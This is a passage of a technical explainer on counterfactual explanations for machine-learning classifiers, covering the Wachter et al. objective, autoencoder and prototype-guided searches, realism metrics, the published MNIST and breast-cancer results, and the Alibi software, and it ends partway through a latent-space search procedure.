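# Counterfactual explanations built with autoencoders and prototypes, and what they show about a classifier's decision boundaries

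## What counterfactuals, autoencoders and prototypes are

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that a machine-learning model classifies differently, and people use it to explain the model's decision on the original. The usual example is a refused loan. A lender's model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have approved her if she earned £45,000. Knowing this leaves out nearly everything about how the model works, but it shows her where the decision changes, and she can check it, dispute it or act on it.

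The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who wanted people to receive such explanations of automated decisions whether or not the law required them. They read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as containing no binding right to an explanation. The law has since moved closer to what they wanted. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, and that handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough.

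It is much harder to change a photograph or a medical record believably than to change an income. Autoencoders and prototypes help with this. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild realistic data, and a prototype is a point that represents a class.

### The nearest input with a different outcome

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers called features, and returns a class. For a loan, the features might be income, debts and age; for an image, they are the brightness values of the pixels. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. If income is the only feature, the boundary is a single point, such as £45,000. With income and debt, it is a line or curve on a plane. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, it is a surface in a space of 784 dimensions. A counterfactual is a point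 on or just past the boundary, near the input being explained.

Wachter and colleagues asked for the nearest such spot. Written as a constrained problem, the task is to find the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs. The constraint is awkward for the optimisers that train neural networks, because those follow slopes and a class label has none: it jumps. Most classifiers, however, compute a smooth score $s(x)$ before they settle on a class. Wachter and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty for missing a target score $y'$:

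$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (s(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term is a prediction loss, the second is the distance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the first counts relative to the second. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data, which is the reverse of ordinary training. In practice, one solves for $x'$ at a modest $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

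A simple example shows the effect of the weight $\lambda$. Suppose the lender's score is income divided by £90,000 and the lender grants loans at scores of 0.5 or more, so the boundary is at £45,000. Distance is measured in units of £10,000. For any $\lambda$ up to 27, the penalty is too weak to justify any change, and the best $x'$ is the original £30,000. The minimum is at £40,000 when $\lambda = 81$, £44,000 when $\lambda = 405$, and £44,900 when $\lambda = 4{,}050$. As $\lambda$ grows, the minimum approaches the boundary from below without reaching it, so the search needs either a tolerance or a target slightly past the boundary.

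With a real network, the objective has many local minima, so Wachter and colleagues started each search from several random points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the other results as alternative explanations, since an applicant who cannot raise her income may still be able to pay off a debt.

The choice of distance matters more than the choice of optimiser. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small network of 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one black student, to whom the network gave a below-average score, the answers were these:

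| | Grade average | LSAT | Race (0 = white, 1 = black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared distance | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared distance, race held to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Weighted absolute distance, race held to 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

Nobody has a race of −0.3, and a grade average of 5.3 is off a scale that ordinarily ends near 4. Squared distance spreads a change over all the features, and without rescaling it treats one point of grade average as equal to one point on the exam, although exam scores vary far more. The last row uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended,

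$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature $k$ typically strays from its median. Dividing by it makes changes cheap in features that vary a lot anyway, and summing absolute differences tends to leave most features untouched.

The last row also shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not rule out an effect of race. For the white students, the same method changed only the exam score, and anyone who saw only those explanations might have concluded that race had no effect.

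### Autoencoders and the data manifold

Clamping race to 0 or 1 by hand was possible because we know which values race can take in that dataset. No such list of valid values exists for images. Almost every setting of 784 pixels looks like television static, and the settings that look like a handwritten digit occupy a tiny part of the space, called the data manifold. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with faces. Moving along the manifold changes the expression or pose but always gives a valid face, while a step off it is likely to give noise. Most work on realistic counterfactuals assumes that real data lie on or near such a thin region, though this is a hypothesis.

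An autoencoder is one way to approximate the region. It has an encoder $E$, which compresses an input to a short code, and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training adjusts both so as to reduce the average reconstruction error

$$\| x - D(E(x)) \|^2$$

over the data. Because the code is short, the network cannot simply copy its input and has to exploit regularities in the data. The space of codes is the latent space, and *Context-dependent manifold learning* (2026) gives the name "learned manifold" to the set of everything the autoencoder can produce as a reconstruction.

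Suppose that applicants' yearly rent is always about a third of their income. Two numbers describe each applicant, but the data lie close to a line, so the code needs only one number, the position along that line. A well-trained linear autoencoder returns an applicant with £30,000 of income and £10,000 of rent almost unchanged. For an applicant with £30,000 of income and £30,000 of rent, it returns roughly £36,000 and £12,000, the closest point on the line. The large gap between input and output suggests that the input was unusual. Researchers use this gap to measure realism. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), for example, counts a counterfactual as plausible if an autoencoder can rebuild it with little error.

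The sign is imperfect. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) warns that an autoencoder does not by itself formally learn the data manifold, even when it reconstructs perfectly. The range of loan applicants that count as realistic is also limited by the range in the autoencoder's training data.

Sparse autoencoders are a different tool. They break a language model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys them.

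### Prototypes

A prototype can be a real example, a point that a model has learned, or an average. For example, if three accepted applicants have the codes (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3) in a two-dimensional latent space, their average, (3, 2), can serve as the prototype of the class "accepted". Decoding it gives the features of a typical accepted applicant.

Averaging codes usually works better than averaging raw inputs. Averaging two faces pixel by pixel produces an image that looks like a double exposure, but decoding points between the faces' codes in an autoencoder's latent space often produces a smooth transition from one face to the other.

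Counterfactual methods can use prototypes in two ways. A method can add a prototype loss to the search objective, which pulls $x'$ towards the prototype of another class. Prototypes can also form the classifier itself. In *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026) trained a model with three prototypes for each handwritten digit. The model assigns a new image to the digit with the nearest prototype, so the classification changes from 9 to 3 at the point where the nearest 3-prototype is as close as the nearest 9-prototype.

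### What makes a counterfactual good

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several properties, five of which recur. Validity is whether the model gives the counterfactual a different class; the £44,900 in the toy case fails by £100. Proximity is how close the counterfactual stays to the original, and sparsity is how few features it changes. The sparsest counterfactual is not always the closest. A £15,000 rise in income changes one feature, while a smaller rise combined with a repaid debt and another year in the same job changes three but may still be closer to the original. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sorts methods by whether they favour proximity or sparsity.

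Plausibility is whether the counterfactual could occur as a real example of its new class. A 19-year-old with twenty years of employment could not, however the model classifies it. Actionability is whether the person concerned could make the change. She may be able to earn more, but she cannot become five years younger. For a counterfactual to be feasible, *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also requires a path to it from the original that runs through existing cases.

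*Reliable Counterfactuals for Machine Learning Models*, an April 2026 overview by Kaden, Paaßen and colleagues, lists the same five names but gives "validity" a different meaning. There it means that a well-defined procedure generates the change to the input. The overview's definition of a counterfactual already requires the changed input to have a different class.

No known method is best on every property. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same data splits and explaining the same models, and each method did well on some properties at the expense of others. The 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues ran in under a second. Its counterfactuals stayed close to the original input but could land in regions where real data are scarce, as one would expect from an objective with a term for proximity and none for plausibility.

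### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

This gap is a serious problem for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Methods for finding such examples were already well developed when Wachter and colleagues wrote, and they described the smallest change that flips an image's class as "a counterfactual by a different name".

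In their overview, Kaden and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by what each compares. Write $c(x)$ for the true class of $x$. A counterfactual is the nearest $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$, so it compares two predictions, and it is meant to explore the model's limits. An adversarial example is any $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ for which $f(x') \neq c(x)$. It compares a prediction with the truth and is meant to fool the model. The distance measures may also differ. An attacker picks one that makes the change hard for people to see, while for an explanation Kaden and colleagues want the one the model relies on, such as Euclidean distance for a standard neural network. This advice is in tension with the weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues, who chose theirs so that people could read the result.

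Under these definitions, one search can produce either. Whenever the model classified the original correctly, $f(x)$ equals $c(x)$ and the two conditions are the same. The objective contains no term for the true class of $x'$, so it does not distinguish a 3 that has turned into a real 9 from a 3 with a few stray dots that the model mistakes for a 9.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by the true class of the changed input. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a classifier that is always correct. One can still find the nearest 9 to a given 3, so the classifier has counterfactuals, but it has no adversarial examples. The two therefore cannot be the same kind of object. In the loan case, an applicant who learns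 that a higher salary would have changed the decision has a counterfactual. If she gets the loan by declaring two pets she does not own, she has found an adversarial example, since nothing about her has changed.

Freiesleben adds a second, lesser difference between attacks and explanations. An attack still works if it changes somewhat more than necessary, but the extra changes make an explanation worse. If the suggested change includes switching the applicant's gender, she will think her gender affected the decision, even if the switch made no difference to the model.

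Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in meaning, since people can make sense of "a higher salary" but not of a slight change to four hundred pixels. Freiesleben answers that attackers do construct adversarial examples for tables of meaningful features, by altering the ones that experts consider irrelevant, and that some methods produce readable counterfactuals for images. This answer seems right about the definitions, but Browne and Swift do explain why an image altered to change its classification so often fails to explain anything. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give some of the formal results on when the two kinds of method coincide.

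The search mostly yields adversarial examples for images and mostly usable counterfactuals for loans. Freiesleben attributes this difference to how much of the space the training data cover. Images of different classes lie far apart, and the model has no training data for the inputs between them. A search for the closest input with another label will probably stop among these inputs, where the label is often wrong. In a table with a few features, less of the space is uncovered, and a sparse change tends to keep the relations between features intact.

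Wachter and colleagues argued that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original input. They thought the problem with altered images was that they lie slightly outside the space of real images. If so, using an autoencoder to keep the search within that space should fix this. Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that many of the dangerous cases are realistic inputs that were absent from the training data. An autoencoder would not exclude these, so a counterfactual that looks natural could still be one that the classifier gets wrong.

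## Building a counterfactual with an autoencoder and class prototypes

A simple way to keep a counterfactual search near realistic inputs is to add the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the objective, which penalizes unrealistic candidates. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) did this. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021; preprint 2019) kept most of that objective and added a term that pulls the search towards a prototype of another class.

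### Penalising what the autoencoder rebuilds badly

Doctors often justify a diagnosis partly by what the patient does not have. Someone with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted explanations of this kind for neural networks. They call features whose presence is enough for the classification "pertinent positives", and features that must be absent "pertinent negatives". For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, and when that line was added, the network classified the image as a 5.

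An image with its pertinent negative added is a counterfactual, found under the restriction that the method may add ink but not remove it. Write $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change to the original input. The search minimises

$$c\,L_{\text{pred}} + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma \,\| x' - D(E(x')) \|_2^2 .$$

The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ replaces the squared penalty of Wachter and colleagues. Let $t$ be the class that the model gives the original, and $s_i(x')$ the model's score for class $i$. Then

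$$L_{\text{pred}} = \max\Big( s_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} s_i(x'),\; -\kappa \Big).$$

Suppose the original is a 5, and the network now gives $x'$ a probability of 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 3, the second most likely class. The loss is the difference, 0.5, and it falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal. If $\kappa$ is zero, moving $x'$ further into the new class doesn't reduce the loss any more. A larger $\kappa$ lets the loss keep falling as the new class's lead grows.

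The two middle terms, the sum of the absolute changes and the sum of the squared changes, keep the change small and together form an elastic net penalty. The last term is the reconstruction error of the changed input, weighted by $\gamma$.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the autoencoder's effect by running the search without it ($\gamma = 0$) and with it ($\gamma = 100$) on MNIST, a standard dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. The network they explained was 99.4% accurate. With the autoencoder, the strokes were thicker and easier to read. For instance, the line that turned a 4 into a 9 was much more pronounced. They supported this comparison with pictures but no measurements.

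*Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) also tests the method on two datasets without an autoencoder. The first contains invoices from a large company, sorted by risk of fraud, and the paper considers any allowed combination of invoice features already reasonable. Experts accepted the pertinent negatives for 94.7% of the 45 invoices they checked. The second contains brain scans of 293 people, too few to train an autoencoder on such high-dimensional data. Every pertinent negative changed the class on all three datasets, so validity was perfect, but the evidence for using the autoencoder came from only a few digits. Two NeurIPS reviewers also questioned its use. One liked the idea but found the statements about the autoencoder "quite subjective" and wanted a discussion of how to choose $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Another could not tell when the autoencoder was necessary.

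Van Looveren and Klaise identified a more basic fault. The reconstruction error depends on whether $x'$ resembles the data in general, not on whether it resembles the new class. If the search alters a few pixels of a 5 until the network outputs 3, the result is still very nearly a 5. An autoencoder trained on thousands of 5s reconstructs it well, so the penalty is small and the search accepts it. In their example, the supposed 3 looks like a 5, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as a clear 5.

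The same thing can happen with tabular data. Van Looveren and Klaise imagine a house that a model values below £500,000. Raising only the number of bedrooms may push the valuation above £500,000. The altered house is still close to houses in general, since only one feature has changed, but its floor area is that of a cheaper house, so it is unlike houses that really are worth more than £500,000. Van Looveren and Klaise would not call this counterfactual interpretable, because an interpretable one must be close both to the training data as a whole and to the training data of the new class. Their term means roughly the same as plausibility, defined earlier.

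### Adding a prototype

Their remedy is one more term. The full loss is

$$L = c\,L_{\text{pred}} + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma \,\| x' - D(E(x')) \|_2^2 + \theta \,\| E(x') - p_j \|_2^2 ,$$

where $p_j$ is the prototype of some class $j$ other than $t$, and $\theta$ is the weight of the prototype loss. This term is the squared distance in latent space between the code of the changed input and the prototype. Unlike the reconstruction error, it gives the search somewhere to go. Once it is in the loss, the autoencoder penalty is optional, and one needs only the encoder. The restriction to adding ink is gone too, so the search may both darken and lighten pixels.

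To explain an input $x$, the method goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of the training data and on $x$, and sort the sample by predicted class.
2. Encode the sample and $x$. In each class $i$ other than $t$, take the $K$ inputs $x_1^i, \dots, x_K^i$ whose codes lie nearest to $E(x)$, and average those codes to get the prototype, $p_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} E(x_k^i)$.
3. Choose the class $j$ whose prototype is nearest to $E(x)$.
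4. Minimise $L$ over $\delta$, starting from no change.

The first step uses the model's predictions instead of the true labels. If the model misclassifies sloppy 4s as 9s, those 4s count as 9s and can enter the average. This suits an explanation of the model, because the prototype should represent what the model classifies as a 9. The second step makes the prototype local to the input. A 7 with a curved top and a 7 with a straight top will usually get different prototypes of the class 9, because different 9s lie nearest to them.

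For the fourth step, Van Looveren and Klaise use the same optimiser as Dhurandhar and colleagues, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (FISTA). Each iteration moves $\delta$ slightly down the slope of every term except the absolute-change penalty. It then shrinks each component of $\delta$ towards zero by $\beta$, setting any component smaller than $\beta$ in magnitude to exactly zero. This shrinking applies the absolute-change penalty and allows many pixels to stay unchanged. Momentum from earlier iterations speeds up the descent, and the search keeps every feature within its allowed range.

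Among the points reached during the search that the model puts in a different class from $x$, the method returns the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty, which may not be the last. That point's class only has to differ from $t$. One would usually expect it to be $j$, but the loss does not guarantee this.

### A worked example

An example with two features can be solved by hand. Suppose a model assigns class C to any input whose second feature is 5 or more. It assigns the rest to class A if the first feature is under 2 and to class B otherwise. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$, which is in A. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the encoder be the identity, so that each input is its own code, and drop the prediction loss and the autoencoder penalty.

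The prototype of B is $(4, 3)$ and that of C is $(2, 6)$. Their distances from the input are $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} = 3.61$ and $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} = 5.10$, so the method chooses B. What remains of the loss is

$$\beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \theta \,\| x + \delta - (4, 3) \|_2^2 .$$

With $\beta = 0$, the minimum lies on the line from the input to the prototype, a fraction $\theta / (1 + \theta)$ of the way. A positive $\beta$ reduces the size of each feature's change by $\beta / (2(1+\theta))$, or to zero if the change is smaller than that.

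| Prototype weight $\theta$ | Absolute-change weight $\beta$ | Minimum of the loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | (1.6, 1.4) | A |
| 1 | 0 | (2.5, 2) | B |
| 1 | 1 | (2.25, 1.75) | B |

A weight of 0.25 is too small to change the class. With $\beta = 0$, the minimum reaches the boundary when $\theta = 0.5$.

The method may return a point closer to the input than the minimum is. With $\theta = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and small, plain gradient steps, the search goes from $(1, 1)$ straight towards $(2.5, 2)$ and enters class B at about $(2, 1.67)$. Every later point is further from the input, so the method returns the first point past the boundary. In this example, the direction of the change depends on the prototype and its size depends on the classifier.

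The example also shows a drawback of using the prototype. The nearest input in class B is $(2, 1)$, which differs from the original input by one unit in one feature, but no choice of $\theta$ and $\beta$ puts the minimum there. The prototype differs from the original input in both features, so the prototype term pulls on both. Keeping the second feature unchanged requires $\beta$ to be at least $4\theta$, and the first feature then moves by less than one unit, too little to change the class.

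### Tables, categories and black boxes

Many tables are too small or simple to justify training an encoder. For these, Van Looveren and Klaise work in the original feature space and find the prototype with k-d trees. A k-d tree stores points by splitting them on one feature after another, which lets a program find a new point's nearest neighbours without comparing it with every stored point. The method builds a tree for each predicted class, finds the $k$-th nearest member of each other class to $x$, and takes the closest of these as the prototype. The prototype is therefore a single real example rather than an average. With $k = 1$, it is the nearest case that the model classifies differently, which may be far from typical of its class.

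Categories need separate treatment, because a gradient step requires numbers, and there is no obvious distance between "high school" and "bachelor's degree". The method can infer such distances from the model's predictions. Let $c_1$ be the number of people in the first category and $c_1^i$ the number of those whom the model puts in class $i$, and define $c_2$ and $c_2^i$ likewise for the second category. The distance between the categories is

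$$\sum_i \left| \frac{c_1^i}{c_1} - \frac{c_2^i}{c_2} \right| .$$

If a model predicts a high income for 60% of people with a bachelor's degree and for 20% of those who stopped at high school, the distance between the two categories is $|0.6 - 0.2| + |0.4 - 0.8| = 0.8$. The other option ignores the model and compares people in the two categories on all their other features, so two levels of education are close if similar people have them. This option can fail if the features are independent of one another. In either case, the method then places the categories on a number line so that the gaps between them match the distances as closely as possible. The search moves along this line, and the method rounds to the nearest category before it runs the classifier.

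Van Looveren and Klaise tried the second option on census data, where a network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The levels of education came out in a sensible order, from dropouts to doctorates. An earlier approach, which places categories by how common they are, had put dropouts between people with bachelor's and associate degrees. For a 46-year-old man with a high-school education and a private-sector job, the counterfactual was a bachelor's degree and a job in state government. Van Looveren and Klaise offered the census data as an illustration and measured nothing on it. They also note that holding chosen features, such as age, at their original values makes the result easier to act on.

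The prediction loss slows the search when the model is a black box, meaning that people can query it but can't see its weights. Software then can't compute the gradient of this loss directly, and has to nudge each feature up and down to see how the prediction changes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each gradient step takes 1,568 predictions. But the prototype already pulls the input towards another class, so one can drop the prediction loss by setting $c = 0$ and query the model just once per step, to check whether the class has changed. In the supplement to the preprint, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) report that 100 steps on a laptop took 54.64 seconds with numerical gradients and 0.53 seconds without the prediction loss.

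Dropping the prediction loss speeds up the search but also reduces the classifier's influence on the result, a drawback that Van Looveren and Klaise do not discuss. The classifier then affects the result only by labelling the sample and by determining which points along the search path count as a change of class. For two models that label the sample and the input identically, the search would follow exactly the same path, and their counterfactuals could differ only in where they lie on it. The direction of the change, which is most of what a person sees in the explanation, would come from the encoder and the data. Such an explanation could therefore look realistic without being faithful to the classifier.

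### Two scores for realism

To measure realism, Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two scores, IM1 and IM2 (for "interpretability metric"). Both need extra autoencoders, each trained on a single class. Let $R_i(x')$ be the reconstruction of $x'$ by the autoencoder for the new class $i$, $R_t(x')$ the reconstruction by the one for the original class, and $R(x')$ the reconstruction by an autoencoder trained on all classes. Then

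$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\| x' - R_i(x') \|_2^2}{\| x' - R_t(x') \|_2^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\| R_i(x') - R(x') \|_2^2}{\| x' \|_1 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both.

IM1 is below 1 when the autoencoder for the new class reconstructs the counterfactual better than the autoencoder for the original class does. IM2 is low when the autoencoder for the new class and the general autoencoder produce nearly the same reconstruction. Both scores are only as reliable as the autoencoders used to compute them. For the 3 that looked like a 5, IM1 was 1.81 and IM2 was 0.15. When Van Looveren and Klaise added the prototype loss and started from a 5 again, the search produced a recognisable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12.

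### Results on handwritten digits

In the main experiment, Van Looveren and Klaise compared six versions of the loss on MNIST, all of which included the elastic net. They drew 50 test images of each digit and ran each search with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals per version. The classifier was a small convolutional network with 98.6% accuracy, and each prototype was the average of the five nearest codes.

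| Other terms in the loss | Time (s) | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

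The autoencoder penalty alone lowered IM1 somewhat and barely changed IM2. The prototype loss alone improved both scores more and cut the search time by 77%. Much of the speedup came from spending less time tuning the weight $c$. When only the prediction loss was there to change the class, most of the search time went to finding a usable value of $c$. If $c$ is too small, the elastic net cancels every change, and if $c$ is too large, the change is no longer sparse.

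Adding the autoencoder penalty to the prototype loss made both scores slightly worse. However, Van Looveren and Klaise set the prototype weight to 200 in the versions without the penalty and to 100 in those with it, so the lower weight could account for the difference. The comparison therefore does not establish whether the penalty is useful once there is a prototype.

Even the best average IM1 on MNIST was 1.10, and a value above 1 means that, by this measure, the counterfactuals were on average still a little closer to their old class than to their new one. A few very high ratios can pull such an average up, however. The method reduced the problem of the 3 that looks like a 5, but the scores are not evidence that it solved the problem. The pictures are more encouraging. In one example that starts from a 2, the versions without a prototype changed a few pixels and left an image that still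 looked like a 2, while all four versions with a prototype produced a clear 0.

In the 2019 supplement, Van Looveren and Klaise also compared sets of counterfactuals with real digits. For each version of the loss, they generated between about 4,400 and 5,400 counterfactuals, took all those that the network classified as, say, 8, and checked how closely their distribution matched that of real 8s. In the classes with enough examples for a reliable test, the versions that did significantly worse than the best one were mostly the two without a prototype. They had to compare class by class because the version with neither a prototype nor an autoencoder did well when all the classes were pooled. Most of its counterfactuals still looked like the real digits used as starting points, and Van Looveren and Klaise compare them to adversarial examples.

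In this test, far more counterfactuals were classified as 8 without a prototype than with one, a difference the paper does not comment on. With the autoencoder penalty and no prototype, 2,819 of 5,377 were classified as 8, and only eight as 1. With the prototype in place of the penalty, 606 of 5,206 were classified as 8. Without a prototype, the search takes whichever class is easiest to reach, and for this network that was very often 8. A user who saw only those explanations might think that most digits border on 8.

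The prototype loss made the counterfactuals less sparse, as the worked example suggests. The version with only the prediction loss and the elastic net gave the smallest changes, which is unsurprising because it had no other terms to balance against them. The prototype loss reduced sparsity less than the autoencoder penalty did, though this advantage shrank when Van Looveren and Klaise averaged over many codes.

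### Results on breast cancer data

The other quantitative experiment used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which has 569 samples, each described by 30 features of its cell nuclei and labeled malignant or benign. Van Looveren and Klaise trained a small network on 550 samples and explained its predictions on the other 19, using five random seeds for each, so each average covers 95 searches. They used k-d trees instead of an encoder in the search and trained autoencoders only to compute the scores.

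| Other terms in the loss | Time (s) | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2.68 | 2,752 | 2.07 | 0.765 |
| Prediction, prototype | 0.35 | 253 | 0.94 | 0.147 |
| Prototype | 0.22 | 182 | 0.88 | 0.141 |

Here the prototype brought the average IM1 below 1. The version without it again gave the sparsest counterfactuals, but sparsity is not clearly an advantage in this dataset. The 30 features are the mean, error and worst value of ten attributes, such as radius and texture. If the worst radius in a sample rises, the mean radius should normally rise too, so a counterfactual that changes only one of them describes an unlikely sample. The searches with a prototype changed more features in total, but more of these belonged to the same attribute. This makes the counterfactuals more plausible, even though they score worse on sparsity.

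In both experiments, using a prototype sped up the search and brought the counterfactual closer to its new class. But the experiments were narrow. Both datasets were small and easy (the breast cancer network classified all 19 test samples correctly), and the method was compared only with versions of the same loss with terms removed. Van Looveren and Klaise devised the two scores themselves and did not test whether people understood the explanations any better.

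### Choosing K and the weights

$K$ sets how typical the prototype is of the new class. When $K$ is small, the prototype is an average of the few members of that class most like the input. They probably lie near the decision boundary, so the counterfactual stays close to the original. Seldon, the company where Van Looveren and Klaise developed the method, published a worked notebook, *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, in which a 7 turns into a 9. With a low $K$, the result looks more like the original 7 and less like an average 9.

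The 2019 supplement compares $K = 2$, 5, 20 and the whole class on MNIST. Realism improved at first as $K$ grew, because the average included more members from well inside the new class. It got worse when the average covered the whole class, which includes examples near quite different classes. The software averages over the whole class by default, according to Seldon's *CFProto* documentation, so it is better to set $K$ explicitly. A value between 5 and 20 is a reasonable start for data like MNIST. With k-d trees, values of $k$ from 1 to 10 all worked well on the breast cancer data.

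For the weights, the published settings are a starting point:

| Weight | What raising it does | Value used on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | Pushes harder for a change of class | Starts at 1, then adjusts |
| $\kappa$ | Rewards a wider margin past the boundary | 0 |
| $\beta$ | Leaves more features unchanged | 0.1 |
| $\gamma$ | Penalises inputs the autoencoder rebuilds badly | 100 |
| $\theta$ | Pulls harder towards the prototype | 100 with the autoencoder penalty, 200 without |

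The software adjusts $c$ over several rounds. If a round finds a counterfactual, the next one uses a smaller $c$, so that the other terms count for more. If it finds none, the next one uses a larger $c$. On the breast cancer data, any $\theta$ from 10 to 200 worked well. These numbers depend on how one scales the data, because the loss adds squared distances in feature space to squared distances in latent space. The MNIST pixels ran from −0.5 to 0.5. With pixels from 0 to 255, or with incomes in pounds, the same weights would balance the terms very differently. Seldon recommends testing the defaults on one's own data and logging each term during the search to check that none dominates.

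Users can also choose the target class themselves. In Seldon's notebook, the nearest prototype to a 9 is a 4, but a user who wants to know what separates the 9 from a 7 can set 7 as the target. The software can discard counterfactuals with a low trust score, which is the ratio of their distance from the old class to their distance from the new one.

### The state of the software

Seldon distributes the method in Alibi, a Python library of explanation tools. The library still works, but its last release was in April 2024. The release notes of Alibi (2024) end with that version, 0.9.6, and Seldon's package page still offered it in November 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *alibi*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, lists code changes as late as about September 2025, 155 open issues and some 13,000 downloads a month. In January 2024 the licence changed from Apache, which allows nearly any use,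 to the Business Source License, which can restrict use in production.

TrueFoundry, which sells tools for running AI systems, bought Seldon in June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI*, 2026). TrueFoundry (2026) lists Alibi's explanation tools among Seldon's contributions to the merged platform but announces no plans for new versions.

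The library's prototype method still depends on constructs from version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, so Seldon's notebook has to switch off version 2 behaviour before running it. The release notes also list two fixes from 2022. Version 0.6.5 removed a bug that had stopped the method from working with categorical features since 0.6.3, and version 0.7.0 corrected the multidimensional scaling it uses to place categories on the number line. Counterfactuals for categorical data computed with a version before 0.7.0 are worth recomputing.

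## Searching inside the autoencoder's latent space

Prototype guidance changes the input itself and uses the autoencoder only to judge or steer the change. The other main way to build a counterfactual changes the input's latent code and decodes the result. Every candidate then comes from the decoder, so the search needs no penalty for unrealistic inputs if the decoder produces only realistic data.

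A latent search can show only what the decoder can produce, so the decoder matters much more here than in prototype guidance, which can work without one. If the decoder blurs small fractures in X-rays, no counterfactual will show one appearing or healing, however much the classifier relies on them.

Many of these methods use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder gives each input a small cloud of codes, described by a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$, instead of a single code. Training minimises

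$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term is a reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the original input a low probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. This term packs the clouds together, filling gaps that an ordinary autoencoder may leave, so codes between those of real inputs usually decode to something realistic.

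### Following the gradient through the decoder

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, encode the input and move its code until the decoded result changes class. In the notation used so far, with $y'$ now standing for the target class, they look for the code $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z} \; d(x, D(z)) + \lambda \, \ell\big(f(D(z)), y'\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss used to train the classifier. The procedure is short:

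1. Encode the input to get the starting code, $z = E(x)$.
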